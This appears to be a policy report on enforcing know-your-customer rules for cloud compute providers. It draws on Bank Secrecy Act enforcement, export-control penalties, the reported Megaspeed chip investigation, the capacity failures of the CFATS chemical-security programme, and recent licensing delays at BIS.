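| Check | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review of all 30 providers | Contradictions between documents | Customers missing from every document | Analyst | 1,200 |
| On-site inspection of ten providers | Large customers whom nobody checked | Payments outside the ledger | Team of three, including a billing specialist | 3,000 |
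| Comparison with chip sales and power use | Undeclared chips and unregistered providers | Who used the chips | Data-centre engineer | 600 |
| 20 test customers | Careless checks on new customers | Favours for existing customers | Investigator | 600 |
| Review of outside audits | Weak procedures | Problems the auditor overlooked | Analyst | 300 |
| Follow-up on 15 tips | Deliberate concealment | Secrets that no employee reports | Investigator and lawyer | 300 |

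Inspections take half the staff time, equivalent to nearly two full-time employees, and inspectors would visit each provider only once every three years. The unit should use the checks that take less time to decide whom to visit sooner. It should begin by checking chip sales, because every other check except a tip starts from a list of known providers, which would not include a company that never registered.

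### Direct inspection or delegation

FinCEN has a few hundred staff, too few to visit thousands of banks, and it leaves most examinations to other agencies. These include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for national banks and the Internal Revenue Service for many money-transfer firms. Those agencies send FinCEN their findings, and FinCEN can impose penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act.

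The drawback is that the examining agency has its own priorities. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reported that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had recorded dozens of weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering controls at HSBC's US bank over several years, but the OCC took no formal action until 2010. The subcommittee criticised the OCC for treating such weaknesses as a consumer-compliance matter rather than a threat to the bank's soundness. HSBC later agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle with US authorities.

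A compute unit has no cloud supervisor to delegate to, but with 30 providers it can do the checks itself. It could carry out ten inspections a year, and its staff would learn how each provider keeps its records. Under the broad scheme, with 1,500 providers, it would have only 40 hours for each, too little for regular visits. It would have to rely on accredited auditors and repeat a sample of their work. Rechecking 5% of the audits at 100 hours each would take 7,500 hours, or the work of nearly five people.

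### Thirteen years without enforcement

The Bank Secrecy Act also shows that companies may ignore a reporting duty that nobody enforces. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the duty until 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim, who cite an article by the lawyer Courtney Linn.

In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash dealings with foreign banks, and paid a $500,000 fine. Reporting by banks then rose sharply, and customers began splitting up their cash to avoid being reported. Someone with $27,000, for example, could make three deposits of $9,000.

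The episode is good evidence that companies will neglect a reporting duty if they see no risk in doing so, but much weaker evidence about how large a penalty has to be. The fine was about 0.04% of the unreported cash, so the amount alone is very unlikely to have frightened other banks. They had also watched a respected bank plead guilty to a crime, attract weeks of bad publicity and face questions from Congress. Dozens of banks then admitted violations of their own. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the publicity, and a rise in reports does not prove that the new ones were useful.

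Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Egan and Heim date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that law only extended it. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed the requirement later that year.

That made cases easier to bring, including against people who had done little wrong. The Internal Revenue Service seized the bank accounts of small businesses because their deposits stayed below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money had come from legal sources in about 91% of them. Congress restricted the practice in 2019. Many honest developers rent from several providers, so a compute law should punish a customer for splitting an order only if the customer meant to avoid the checks. It should require proof of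 that intent, such as false ownership papers or messages about staying below the threshold.

### How large a fine has to be

A simple model of deterrence is more help with the size of a fine than the Bank of Boston case. A provider that cares only about money will break the rule if its gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To deter it, the fine must satisfy:

fine > gain ÷ chance of detection

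Suppose a provider would earn $70 million in profit from a $350 million order and has a 10% chance of getting caught if it hides the customer. The fine would have to exceed $700 million for hiding the customer to lose money on average. If better inspections raised the chance of getting caught to 50%, a fine above $140 million would be enough.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. For the $350 million order, the maximum would be $700 million, slightly too little to deter this provider at a 10% chance of detection. The scheme's statute should copy this formula, because a fixed maximum would be either trivial for Amazon or ruinous for a small host.

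Actual export penalties have been smaller, but they are no longer trivial. In July, Kessler told Congress about a $95 million administrative penalty on Cadence Design Systems for illegally exporting chip-design software, and a $36 million settlement with Bosch over goods and software that reached a company on the Entity List. He also said his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. That lowers the chance of detection, so by the formula above, the maximum fine must be larger to have the same effect.

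### A ladder of responses

Most missed reports will probably be mistakes, especially in the first year. If the unit fined providers for every one, they would consult lawyers before answering a simple question. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually start with persuasion and move to harsher measures when a company does not cooperate. They also argued that companies cooperate more readily if they know the regulator is prepared to use those measures. The steps below apply this approach to compute providers, with illustrative deadlines.

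| Response | When to use it | Evidence needed | Right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The provider misunderstood a rule | The provider's own question or an inspector's note | Informal discussion |
| Warning with a deadline | Several files have the same gap | Written inspection findings | Provider has 14 days to reply |
| Fine | The provider failed to report carelessly or deliberately, or ignored a warning | Documents showing that a breach is more likely than not | Notice, access to the evidence, a hearing and an appeal to a court |
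| Suspension of a customer's service | A customer may be dangerous and the facts are unclear | Reasonable grounds, which the official records in writing | Provider and customer can object at once; the order ends after ten days unless an official renews it |
| Ban on new customers above the threshold | The provider repeatedly refuses to correct its checks | A pattern over at least two inspections | Hearing first, except in an emergency |
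| Criminal referral | Someone knowingly lied or hid a customer | Evidence of intent, which prosecutors must later prove beyond reasonable doubt | Defence at trial |

Suspending a customer's service is one of the enforcement steps, but it isn't a punishment for the provider, since it can follow a correct report. Because it has to happen fast, it needs less evidence than a fine and should be short. The statute should protect the provider from lawsuits by the customer over the suspension, or the provider will have a reason to delay.

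The unit does not have to take the steps in order. It should refer a provider that forged ownership papers straight to the Justice Department. Criminal penalties are severe. In one chip-smuggling case, a defendant faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for conspiring to violate export law, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors alleged that he took part in conversations about giving officials false information on who the ultimate customer was.

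The unit also needs to be sure that courts will uphold its fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought a fine, so the commission could not decide the case before its own judge. It is less clear how far that reasoning applies to a failure to file a report. Congress could avoid years of argument by letting a provider choose between the unit's own hearing and a federal court.

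A provider that reports its own mistake should face a much smaller fine. BIS's penalty guidelines generally halve the starting point for a fine when a company reports a violation before the agency learns of it. During the first year, the unit could go further and waive fines for honest errors that a provider discloses and corrects within 30 days.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Rules on evidence and hearings are of little use if a company can get an investigation stopped. Some current and former officials say political appointees stalled chip investigations at the Commerce Department. The department denies this, and no court or official inquiry has established it. Megaspeed is the case with the most public detail.

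#### What the government has confirmed

The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement in mid-November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Justice later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the departments did not say when, and they announced no charges against Megaspeed.

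Investigators wanted to know whether advanced chips had physically gone to China. Megaspeed was developing data centres across Southeast Asia that reportedly served Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Providing computing services to Chinese customers was not in itself illegal, as NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* points out.

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred. One of the seven companies is Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and Alibaba called its listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

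#### What officials allege

International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* relays a New York Times report of 9 November that the Commerce inquiry stopped in 2025. According to the report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed BIS investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting and said Kessler had given him permission to contact them. The investigators declined. Some feared the contact could compromise the case, because they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject. Justice then asked Commerce to pause its inquiry and took over the case.

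According to Business Today, BIS staff on the case were also told to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. People familiar with the matter told reporters that no other company had such an arrangement. It meant that investigators had to go through a political appointee to reach their main source of sales records, though there could have been an innocent reason for it, such as preventing leaks or contradictory requests.

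No interim export ban followed the reported suspension of the administrative inquiry, according to Yeni Şafak. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, criticised the suspension in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

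In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm said that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators took leads to the FBI. One source put the number at 50 or 60. These are serious claims from people who could know, but the sources are anonymous, and CBS did not publish documents that would let readers check the claims.

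#### How Commerce, Nvidia and Megaspeed reply

Commerce said it had followed regulations in handling the Megaspeed case. An official there said Kessler did not order agents to share information or tell them to meet Nvidia, and that he answered the forwarded email within hours, telling them to follow the rules. A spokesman for Lutnick told CBS that any claim of interference was "completely false". In their joint statement, the two departments said they had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

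Nvidia said that it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. It has also argued that it had Commerce's permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that Megaspeed went on the "no sell" list after it stopped Nvidia from inspecting some boxes.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. It also said Singapore had ended its investigation without acting against the company. Singapore's government said in November that its investigation of Megaspeed and six people was continuing, as HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports.

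The public record shows that Nvidia was both the investigators' source of evidence and a possible subject of the case, and that its lawyer believed he could approach the agents through the head of their agency. That is a weakness even if nobody exploited it. The record does not show that Nvidia's email caused the transfer to Justice, or that Nvidia received favourable treatment.

#### Protecting an investigation from pressure

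A compute regulator will often face the same situation, because a few large providers will hold most of the evidence and will know its senior officials from consultations on the rules. A company should be able to give investigators information, but only in writing and through one named contact. If an executive raises an open case with the Commerce Secretary or another political appointee, the appointee should record the conversation and send the record to the inspector general within a day.

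A career official should decide whether to open, pause or close a case. A superior who overrules that decision should have to explain why in a signed, dated document and send a copy to the inspector general. A determined secretary could still interfere by moving staff or cutting their budget, but Congress could request the document instead of having to reconstruct events from anonymous sources.

The agreement with the Justice Department should also let prosecutors pause the unit's interviews, but never its power to suspend a customer's access to chips. Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask a civil agency to wait, because its interviews can alert suspects or complicate a trial. A pause should expire after, say, 60 days unless Justice renews it in writing.

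The delay over the Entity List suggests a related safeguard. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not. Listings are decided by a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. It adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, according to BIS in the Federal Register (2024).

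On paper, State, Defense and Treasury could have outvoted the other two. Bessent's explanation, quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), was that "Commerce has the pen". If he is right, controlling the paperwork mattered more than having the votes. Any agency on such a committee should be able to force a vote within 30 days of making a proposal.

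### Inspections in other countries

The unit's inspectors can enter a data centre in Virginia under powers from Congress, but they need the host government's consent to enter one in Malaysia or Singapore. That is why the officers who visited Megaspeed in June 2025 included Singaporeans. The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres to answer suppliers' questions about their customers, but it cannot give American officials the right to enter and check the answers.

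BIS has some leverage when a government refuses an inspection. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can begin adding a company to its Unverified List if the host government prevents an inspection for 60 days. Being on the list makes it harder for the company to buy US goods. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. This policy suits machine tools that stay in a factory for years, but it is too slow for compute, because a 60-day training run could finish before the first deadline. The unit should get consent in advance by making short-notice inspection a condition of each large chip sale and asking the host government to agree to that condition when it approves the data centre.

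Inspections also require an official nearby. Kessler's budget request would increase the number of BIS enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. They would still have to cover every kind of controlled export, and few are likely to know cloud billing. For the most difficult visits, the unit could send a billing specialist from Washington to join the local officer.

Technology may reduce the number of visits. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan export bill, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. An inspector could then confirm without a visit that a chip was in Johor and not Shenzhen, although the signal would not reveal who was renting it.

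Host governments can collect information that the United States cannot. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures are more useful together. Business Today cites Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors in November 2025. At up to 1,400 watts each, those processors alone would need almost 25 megawatts at full load. If the data centres that declared them were using only five megawatts, Malaysian officials would have reason to ask whether the chips were idle, in storage or somewhere else. The US unit could compare the figures with the seller's records only if Malaysia shared them.

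Sharing between governments has to work in both directions, because a government that gets little help with its own case has less reason to let American inspectors in next time. RedState, a partisan conservative site, reports that Singapore asked for American help in tracing server shipments and that two unnamed people described limited cooperation from Washington. The claim is thinly sourced, and Singapore has since said that it agreed to continue consultations with the United States.

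The United States can also threaten governments that do not cooperate. When Commerce issued the November rule, it said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that its response could include import restrictions. Such a threat may get a government to sign an agreement, but it is a poor way to get a local official to pass on a suspicion about a customer, which depends on a routine channel between people who trust each other with confidential files.

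### Models for sharing information

Financial regulators have such a channel in the Egmont Group, which connected 166 national financial intelligence units in 2023. If a suspect in Singapore owns an account in London, the Singaporean unit can ask its British counterpart about it over a secure network, without going through diplomats. The unit that supplies the information normally decides how the other may use it. The information usually serves only as a lead, and a prosecutor who wants to use the underlying records in court generally has to request them again under a legal-assistance treaty, which can take months.

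A compute version could start with five or six countries that host many advanced chips. Each national unit would answer narrow questions, such as whether a named customer rents more than a certain number of chips in its country and who the customer says its owners are. The members would need to agree on what counts as a chip-hour and on a deadline for answers. The usual pace of international requests would be too slow when a training run is already under way, so the deadline in those cases should be two working days.

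Egmont also has conditions for membership. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's financial intelligence unit over concerns that the unit lacked independence and did not protect confidential information. Egmont lifted the suspension after Nigeria passed a law the following year making the unit independent. A US compute unit might have to meet the same conditions. A foreign regulator that had read about Megaspeed would reasonably ask whether a cabinet official or a large chip company could learn what the regulator had shared.

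The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries rather than exchanging files on suspects. It sets 40 recommendations, sends teams from member countries to judge how well each country applies them, and publishes lists of those that fall short. Egan and Heim describe how members then apply extra checks to customers from the worst performers, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after it was put on the milder "grey list".

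That pressure works because almost every country needs access to international banks. A compute body would have similar influence while most countries depended on advanced chips from a few suppliers in cooperating countries. It would have less if China began to export good substitutes. FATF also took years to build its standards and reviews after the G7 founded it in 1989. A small group on the Egmont model could begin exchanging answers much sooner, and its members would learn from early cases which standards a larger body needed.

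## How a shortage of capacity shows

Foreign regulators and providers have little reason to send the unit confidential files if it can't deal with them. An overloaded agency can look busy for years by reporting how many forms it receives. In the United States, the office that ran a chemical-security programme begun in 2007 took on more work than its staff could handle, and BIS has done the same since 2025.

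### Forty thousand filings and no approved plans

In late 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) six months to write rules to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) resembled a compute reporting scheme. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold for each, such as 10,000 pounds for butane. Any site holding a listed chemical at or above its threshold had to file a form online. DHS then decided which sites were high-risk, sorted them into four tiers and required each high-risk site to submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan, visit the site, approve the plan and return later to check that the site was following it.

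According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), about 40,000 facilities filed and DHS classed about 4,400 of them as high-risk. The later steps, which needed skilled people, barely began.

In July 2011 DHS put a new director, Penny Anderson, in charge of the division that ran the programme. That November she and her deputy sent their superiors a memo about its problems. Companies had submitted about 4,200 security plans, but the two wrote that the division had not approved any plans or carried out any compliance inspections (Caldwell 2012, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO testimony to Congress).

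The division had enough money and posts, but many of its staff did not fit the work. DHS had put about $442 million into the programme since 2007, and the division had 242 authorised posts in 2012. Fox News obtained the memo, and its *Beset by Strife at Chemical Security Office* reported that more than half of about 200 staff worked on inspections and enforcement, although nobody had designed an inspection procedure. Managers had hired many inspectors before defining the job. Many came from law enforcement, and some still wanted to carry a gun. The division had also bought hazmat suits and climbing ropes, although it had no role in emergencies.

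The memo gave its authors' opinions and was not an audit. Senior officials told GAO that it lacked balance, and one thought it was too negative. But 11 of the 12 managers responsible for fixing the problems agreed that the proposed changes were necessary, which supports the memo's main findings.

Anderson partly blamed pressure to move at an "impractical pace". That could explain the early hiring mistakes, but DHS published its main rule roughly on time, in April 2007, and had still not approved any plans four and a half years later.

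Congress learned of all this from the leak. At a March 2012 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Dan Lungren, said that DHS had never mentioned the problems at numerous earlier hearings and briefings (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program*, 2013). Even Rand Beers, the under secretary responsible, said he had not known their full extent until 2011.

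### How DHS cleared the backlog

The first bottleneck was that reviewers misunderstood the rules. DHS had written 18 broad security standards so that each site could choose how to meet them. The reviewers had no guidance on judging a plan as a whole, so they used the standards as a checklist. In late 2011 the division told them to look at the whole plan, but specialists still read each plan one after another, and a single quality reviewer had to check thousands of plans at the end.

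From July 2012, teams of specialists read each plan at the same time. If they found a gap, they returned the plan at once and sent an inspector to help the site correct it. They also let a plan go forward with one question still open if it could be settled during the site visit.

The division approved 18 plans in the second half of 2012 and expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. About 3,120 plans were waiting, so GAO calculated:

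3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, and 3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months

GAO reported this as seven to nine years. At the rate of those first six months, the division would have needed about 87 years, though a new process usually speeds up. Officials called the change a "quantum leap" but could not show how much time it had saved, because they had not recorded how long the old reviews took.

The division did speed up. In 2014 it had approved about 750 plans and had roughly 3,200 pending, according to The Hill. By April 2015 about 900 were still pending. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that clearing them would take nine to 12 months, or 75 to 100 plans a month. Officials credited the new review process, better guidance and new case-management software. GAO later reported that DHS had eliminated the backlog.

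Extra posts probably mattered less, at least at first, because DHS had asked for the same 242 posts for 2013. The task had also become smaller, as the number of high-risk sites fell from about 4,400 in 2013 to about 2,900 in 2015.

Once the plans had been cleared, inspectors began checking whether sites had kept the promises in them. Of the first 69 sites they checked, 34 had missed at least one deadline. The division had no written procedure for handling missed deadlines, so some sites got more extra time than others.

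Some of the original filings were also wrong. GAO estimated that 44% of the sites with a toxic-release risk had misreported how far a poisonous cloud could spread. DHS used that distance to decide which sites were high-risk, but did not check it for sites it had already placed outside the high-risk group. A compute regulator could likewise fail to check a provider's understated report of a customer's usage, because the low figure would keep the customer out of the analysts' queue.

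### The day the authority expired

The programme kept its staff but lost its capacity when Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme by then, could no longer require reports, inspect sites or enforce security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) quotes the agency's estimate that about 160 inspections a month were not taking place.

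CISA also had to stop checking workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it closed the website that companies used for this, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Companies could still run their own credit checks. CISA said that over four months companies had made access decisions about roughly 36,000 people without a watchlist check, and that it would likely have found a terrorist suspect among them. That claim looks too strong, because the checks had found just over ten people with possible terrorist ties since they began in about 2015, or roughly one every nine months.

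An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a programme, but it can also end one that most members want to keep. A compute statute could keep existing duties in force for a year after that date, while forbidding the unit to add new ones. That would give Congress time to act and give specialists less reason to leave as the date approaches.

### Departures and delays at BIS

BIS, by contrast, lost people who knew the work. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, drew on more than 20 unnamed people and public staff profiles. It found turnover of nearly 20% in Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and decides licences. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. The office responsible for the 2024 proposed cloud rule had lost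 about half its roughly 85 people.

BIS's total staff fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, which implies a drop from about 530 people to 430. If BIS still had the 585 funded posts it had in 2024, more than a quarter were empty. It hoped to add 100 people by July.

On 29 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about the delays. She put the staff loss at roughly 20%, citing a June 2026 GAO report, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, so it does not independently confirm the count for BIS.

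According to Warren, the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The semiconductor industry's trade association gave a figure of 76 days for the first half of 2025. That figure covers its members' exports of both older and advanced chips, not just AI chips, to allies such as Canada and Japan. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that such exports need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the association's sample contains unusually difficult cases, and Warren's comparison is fairer.

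BIS also processed fewer licences. Warren puts the 2025 total at 30,500, 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023, while Bloomberg's sources say the number fell about 25% from the previous year.

### Why licences slowed down

Part of that fall reflects lower demand. The person familiar with BIS said companies had submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024. If BIS had processed 25% fewer licences, the drop in applications would account for more than half of the decline.

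The same person also blamed the 43-day government shutdown. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, so it cannot explain the delays that the chip association measured in the first half of the year, or Warren's total, which comes from BIS's report for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September.

Lost staff are an obvious cause, since a new licensing officer needs time to learn which questions to ask about a chip order. Central sign-off is another. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did, and that Lutnick often demanded the final say. BIS handles more than 100 applications a day. If Kessler spent three minutes on each, he would need more than five hours a day, and applications would wait for him as the chemical plans waited for their single quality reviewer.

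The person familiar with BIS called the account of Lutnick's role false and said that closer political control had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended a "hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. Some delay may therefore be deliberate. Taking longer to check a doubtful buyer is not a failure, but that defence is weaker for routine applications.

Work can also stop when the government keeps changing its policy, because officers then can't decide whether a buyer may have advanced chips. BIS issued its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies and suspended it within weeks, and Commerce withdrew a proposed replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg also saw evidence of an order, in effect in March 2025, for licensing officers to suspend all processing. Kessler later told staff that there was no pause, and some groaned.

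The timing suggests that staff losses were not the main cause at first. Licensing was already slow in early 2025, when officers were under orders to stop processing licences, and many of the departures came later. The departures may matter more now, because BIS has fewer experienced people to work through any backlog.

Funding new posts would help with only one of these causes, and most of BIS's recent budget increase is for enforcement. Kessler did not mention licensing delays in his prepared testimony to Congress in July.

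Recording when each file moves from one desk to the next separates the causes. Suppose a licence takes 62 days, with 20 spent with a licensing officer, 25 with other departments and 17 waiting for the under secretary. Hiring enough officers to halve the first stage would save ten days, while removing the final wait would save 17 at no cost. Warren asked for some of this information by 12 August, including whether Kessler reviews applications himself and how many applications BIS receives and processes.

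The November 2026 rule sets a 17 February deadline for existing data centres. At the 2023 average of 38 days, an operator could apply on 10 January and expect an answer in time. At the 2025 average of 62 days, it would have to apply by 17 December, and at 76 days by 3 December. Reviews may take even longer, because officers have no earlier cases under this rule to follow. If many applications are still open in February, BIS will have to either rush its decisions or extend the deadline, which would let restricted companies keep using the chips.

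### Five numbers for Congress

After the chemical memo leaked, Lungren asked DHS for quarterly reports on plan approvals, changes to the risk formula, inspector hiring and training, and leadership changes. Congress could require similar reports in a compute statute from the start. The warning levels below are illustrative and suit a narrow scheme with about 30 providers.

| Measure | Reading that signals trouble | How to game it | Safeguard |
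|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unread report | More than five working days | Open every report and mark it as read | Count a report as unread until an analyst records a reasoned decision |
| Share of reports acted on | Below 10% or above 90% for two quarters | Send a routine letter and call it action | Count only substantive questions, pauses and referrals |
| Time to first inspection | No inspections in the first year, or any provider waiting more than three years | Count courtesy visits | Count only visits in which inspectors choose files from the billing ledger |
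| Vacancies in technical posts | Any of the eight skills without a permanent specialist for 60 days | Abolish the post or give one person two jobs | Compare with the staffing plan that Congress approved |
| Date of the last threshold review | More than eight months ago | Reissue the old number with a new date | Publish the calculation and how many customers other thresholds would cover |

The age of the oldest unfinished report is a better warning of a capacity shortage than the average processing time, which normally counts only finished cases. If the unit closes nine reports in two days each and leaves another untouched for 60 days, its average is still two days. BIS's 62-day average also understates delays if, as Warren says, some applications are on hold indefinitely.

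If the government acts on only a small share of reports, analysts may not be reading them, or the rules may be making providers report harmless customers. If it acts on a very high share, providers may be sending only the obvious cases. The inspector general should reread a sample of closed reports to find out which explanation is right.

"Acted on" also needs a careful definition. Within a few months of the chemical memo, Fox News cited 38 approved plans, Lungren said DHS had given final approval to none, and Beers reported 55 conditional authorisations. They were probably counting different stages of the same process. In 2013 the DHS inspector general blamed misunderstandings about the programme's progress on confusing terms and a lack of proper measures (Chemical Facility Security News, *DHS OIG Publishes Report on CFATS*, 2013).

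Counts of visits can be just as misleading. By February 2012 the chemical division had made 925 "compliance assistance visits", in which inspectors advised companies. These may have been useful, but inspections to check compliance did not begin until September 2013, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) warned that some sites might be due for a second inspection before DHS had finished the first round.

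Vacancy figures would not have shown the chemical division's main problem, which was that people with the wrong skills filled its posts. The unit should count a technical post as filled only when its holder has passed a practical test, such as working out a customer's total operations from a real invoice. A post covered by an acting manager who already has another job should count as vacant. BIS gave some senior officials two roles each after staff left, which can make an organisation chart look complete.

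The eight-month limit for threshold reviews matches the halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Without a fixed date, a review is easy to forget. GAO found in 2013 that the chemical division was using five-year-old data on terrorist threats, although DHS updated the data every year, and the division's officials had not noticed. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the programme had not updated its guidance on cybersecurity and other standards for more than ten years.

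All five numbers measure activity, and a unit could meet every target without catching anyone. GAO made a similar criticism of the chemical programme in 2018, finding that DHS had made good progress on inspections but was not evaluating how much they reduced the sites' vulnerability. Congress should also ask how many of the unit's fictitious test customers the providers reported. That number is harder to manipulate if the inspector general designs some of the tests.

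The inspector general should take the numbers directly from the case software and send them to Congress every quarter. The chemical programme's managers had a strong incentive to describe it as a success, and their superiors relied on the managers' accounts.

### Adding duties as staff arrive

The unit can avoid a backlog by taking on its duties in stages. A workable rule is to start a new duty only when trained staff can do the expected work in 80% of their time and no report has gone unread for five working days or more in the previous three months. The spare 20% is for busy weeks and unexpected departures.

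Two trained analysts, for example, have 3,200 productive hours a year. Eighty percent of that is 2,560 hours, enough for about 213 reports at 12 hours each. They could handle 50 or 200 reports a year, but not 500.

| Stage | New duty | What the unit needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers identify customers above the threshold and keep records | Written guidance and someone to answer questions |
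| 2 | Providers report high-risk customers | Trained analysts and an official who can order a pause |
| 3 | Providers send usage statements for customers above 10% of the threshold | Data engineers, ownership analysts and a tested database |
| 4 | Inspectors make regular visits | A written procedure and a billing specialist |
| 5 | The unit lowers the threshold or extends the rules to more resellers | A new staffing estimate and the money to meet it |

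Hiring has to follow the same order. The chemical division recruited inspectors years before they had inspections to do, and the unit would waste scarce specialists in the same way if it hired a full inspection team at stage 1.

Within each stage, the unit should begin with the riskiest cases. In January 2013 the chemical programme had 117 sites in its top risk tier and 406 in the second. At 30 to 40 approvals a month, DHS could have approved all 523 in 13 to 17 months, while the whole queue would have taken seven to nine years.

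The obvious objection to waiting until the government has finished hiring is that harm could occur before then. A year's delay is long enough for six consecutive 60-day training runs, and a customer with something to hide would know when the checks were due to begin.

Stage 1 covers part of that gap, because it needs few officials and leaves records that investigators can use later. A filing duty can also change behaviour before anyone enforces it. By early 2012 more than 1,600 chemical sites had removed all their listed chemicals and over 700 had reduced their stocks below the high-risk level, and DHS believed many had done so because of the new rules. Some may only have moved the chemicals or ordered smaller amounts more often, as a compute customer could move abroad or split its order. The effect depends on companies expecting an inspection eventually, and banks largely ignored their cash-reporting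 duty when no inspectors came.

The unit could cover the largest orders before stage 2 by requiring reports on the ten biggest customers from the first day, whether or not they look suspicious. At 12 hours each, the reports would take one analyst less than a month.

More seriously, phasing gives a veto to whoever controls hiring. An administration that dislikes the scheme could leave the analysts' posts empty and then say that the conditions for stage 2 had not been met. The statute should therefore set a final date for each stage, such as 18 months after the law takes effect for stage 2. If the unit still lacks staff on that date, the duty should begin anyway for the highest-risk customers, with analysts on loan from other agencies. The Commerce Secretary should also have to explain the empty posts to Congress in public.
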